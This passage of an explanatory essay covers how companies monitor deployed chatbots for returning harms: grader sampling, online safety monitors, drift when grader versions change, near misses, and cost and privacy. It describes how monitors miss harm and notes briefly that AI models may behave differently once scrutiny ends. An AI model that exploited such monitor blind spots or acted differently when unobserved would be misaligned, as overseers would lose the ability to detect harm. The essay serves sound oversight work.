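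Li describes a way to adjust the sample size as evidence builds up. A cheap grader scores everything, and a better one scores a small share that grows towards 100% as the gambler's money approaches the alarm level. In his simulations, this cost 21–28% as much as using the better grader on everything, but it detected declines more slowly, and on the faintest declines it did no better than a fixed sample of the same cost. Of the versions he combined with a check on the grader, the cheapest missed most declines in quality.

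A company can also keep an automatic check running inside every conversation. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues studied a simple design in which a second model scores how safe the conversation looks at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They used labelled conversations to set the threshold so that the share of safe conversations flagged stays below a chosen limit.

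In tests, this design kept false alarms within the limit, performed about as well as more complicated methods, and raised alarms earlier. How much it caught depended on the scoring model. It found nearly all harmful outputs in a dataset that the scoring model had been specially trained for, but fewer than 80% in a set of red-teaming conversations scored by a general safety model. In a separate test on mathematical errors, with a false-alarm limit of 30%, using the monitored model's own confidence as a free substitute for the scoring model reduced the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50%.

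The guarantee assumes that the labelled conversations come from the same distribution as the ones the monitor will see later. New users or new methods of attack break that assumption, and they are also likely reasons for a risk to return. False alarms are another problem when the harm is rare, as in OpenAI's detection of users in distress. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful and the monitor flags 5% of the safe ones, the total number of flags would rise by no more than 2% if the share of harmful conversations doubled.

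### When the grader changes

A company that relies on an AI grader will eventually replace it, or the supplier will update it. Either change can look like a trend in the risk. Suppose 20 of 20,000 conversations are harmful and the old grader catches 80% of them, so the company records 16 cases. If the new grader catches only half, the count falls to 10, and someone may report a 38% improvement even though the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate doubles in the month the grader changes, the count rises only from 16 to 20. NHTSA's new crash-reporting thresholds also made its earlier and later crash counts not directly comparable, but NHTSA announced the thresholds, whereas a supplier may update a grader without telling anyone.

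In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer models grade more strictly. They had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a set of constructed test cases, but on ordinary proposals the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

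The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the research proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, so someone who read a few of its explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong. A monthly chart of its scores would have been almost flat. The fault appeared with research proposals but not with computer code, so a company has to test a grader on the kind of material it will grade.

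When Zhang and Yang selected the best 30% of proposals, 37% to 59% of the selection changed with the new version of the grader. Some of this was noise, because even the same version gives different scores when it grades the same proposals twice. Zhang and Yang estimate that the change of version added 12 to 35 percentage points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares eight graders on four datasets and likewise treats a new grader as a new measuring instrument.

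The main protection is to have the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of old cases that people have already labelled. Since the cases and labels stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from a change in the grader. Li had the grader re-score one of 200 such cases for every five new items. This detected a real switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on a second. With 50 cases and one re-score for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

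With too few old cases, a company can also mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product. When Li simulated a grader that had become harsher, the smaller set responded so slowly that the monitor identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. A company might then withdraw a model that had nothing wrong with it. In monitoring for harm, a grader that becomes more lenient is the greater danger, because a real rise in harm could go unreported.

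Zhang and Yang propose about 200 gradings of old cases before a new grader takes over, and a different response to each kind of result:

- If the grader gives nearly everything the same score, or no longer separates good cases from bad, do not use it.
- If it ranks the cases in a different order, grade the old material again with the new version or keep the old one.
- If it is only more lenient or strict overall, convert its scores to the old scale.

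The third response can leave substantial errors. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions disagreed in 33% of cases about whether a proposal passed. Converting the scores reduced this to 19%. Disagreement on the test set had been only 12.5%, which understated the problem.

For a rare harm, the fixed set needs many more harmful cases than a random sample would contain, because 200 random conversations would probably include none. It should also include pairs that differ only in the detail that makes one of them harmful. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders that were very good at ignoring irrelevant edits (0.945 on a scale where 1 is perfect) were poor at responding to edits that should have changed the verdict (0.319). A chart of such a grader's scores could stay flat while the conversations got worse.

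Li's method depends on the human labels remaining correct. If clinicians change their view of what a good answer to a suicidal user looks like, the company has to relabel the old cases and set a new baseline.

### Harm that an alarm cannot prevent

An alarm based on counting cases goes off only after cases have occurred. In the chatbot example, each conversation in a sample of 2,000 represents 5,000 others, so by the time the sample contains seven harmful ones, tens of thousands of people may have had one. The company can still limit the damage if the harm is reversible. But if a single case could kill thousands of people, as with a biological weapon, the alarm would come too late. The company then has to keep the safeguard in place while it watches for earlier signs, such as a higher score on a capability test or a blocked attempt.

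Near misses are the most useful early signs of a returning risk because they are more common than disasters. Sidhu and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries collect them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Reduced monitoring can also miss a harm that the retained measure was never meant to count. Waymo's crash reports could not have revealed that its cars were passing stopped school buses. A chatbot company that counts only conversations about suicide would miss a rise in delusions. The company can reduce this danger by having people read a few hundred random conversations each quarter without a checklist and describe anything that worries them. They will find only fairly common problems, since a few hundred conversations are unlikely to include a harm that occurs once in 10,000. People, companies and AI models may also behave differently once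 they know scrutiny has ended, so the remaining checks should be unannounced and hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

### Monitoring that never stops

Some researchers would not reduce monitoring at all. Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue in *CENTRY* that an AI system's risk is not fixed, because its software, data, users and surroundings keep changing. They propose a program that runs for as long as the system does. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures the prediction's error, infers whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source of the risk, and updates itself. It then limits the system's use of whichever component looks dangerous.

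Banerjee and Raju's argument about changing risk is sound, and it is the reason for having restart triggers. Their program is harder to rely on, because its formal guarantees depend on stated assumptions and, as they acknowledge, behaviour alone may not reveal which component caused a problem. The basic version also leaves out users, human oversight and outside tools, although new users and new tools are two of the most likely reasons for a risk to return. A company could not yet use such a program in place of a simple count of harmful cases.

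Automated grading is so cheap that there is little reason to cut it. By Li's figures, grading a short exchange of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) costs $0.0002 with a cheap model and $0.0016 with a strong one. At those prices, grading all 10 million conversations a month would cost about $2,000 with the cheap model or $16,000 with the strong one, though long conversations would cost more. Monitoring AI agents at work is much more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it requires 20% extra computing.

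Staff time is usually the larger cost. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the 10 million conversations and a person needs two minutes to dismiss each flag, the company pays for more than 300 hours of reading a month. Reviewing only a random sample of the flags would be enough to estimate the harm rate but would leave most of the affected users without help.

Privacy is a better reason than money to limit monitoring. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and a company that grades every conversation analyses all of it indefinitely. Sidhu and colleagues note that replacing names with pseudonyms may not be enough, because research has shown ways to re-identify people. Reading 2,000 random conversations intrudes on far fewer people, but a rise would take much longer to detect.

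A company could have software grade every conversation, store only the monthly counts and have people read a small sample. It would then detect a returning risk quickly without keeping a permanent archive. But investigators couldn't regrade old conversations when the grader changed, so the company would still need a fixed set of labelled cases, ideally from users who had agreed to let it keep them. This level of monitoring is worth continuing for as long as the product is in use if the harm is severe and irreversible. The intrusion is harder to justify for minor harms after several stable years, when a small random sample and written criteria for restarting full monitoring are usually enough.
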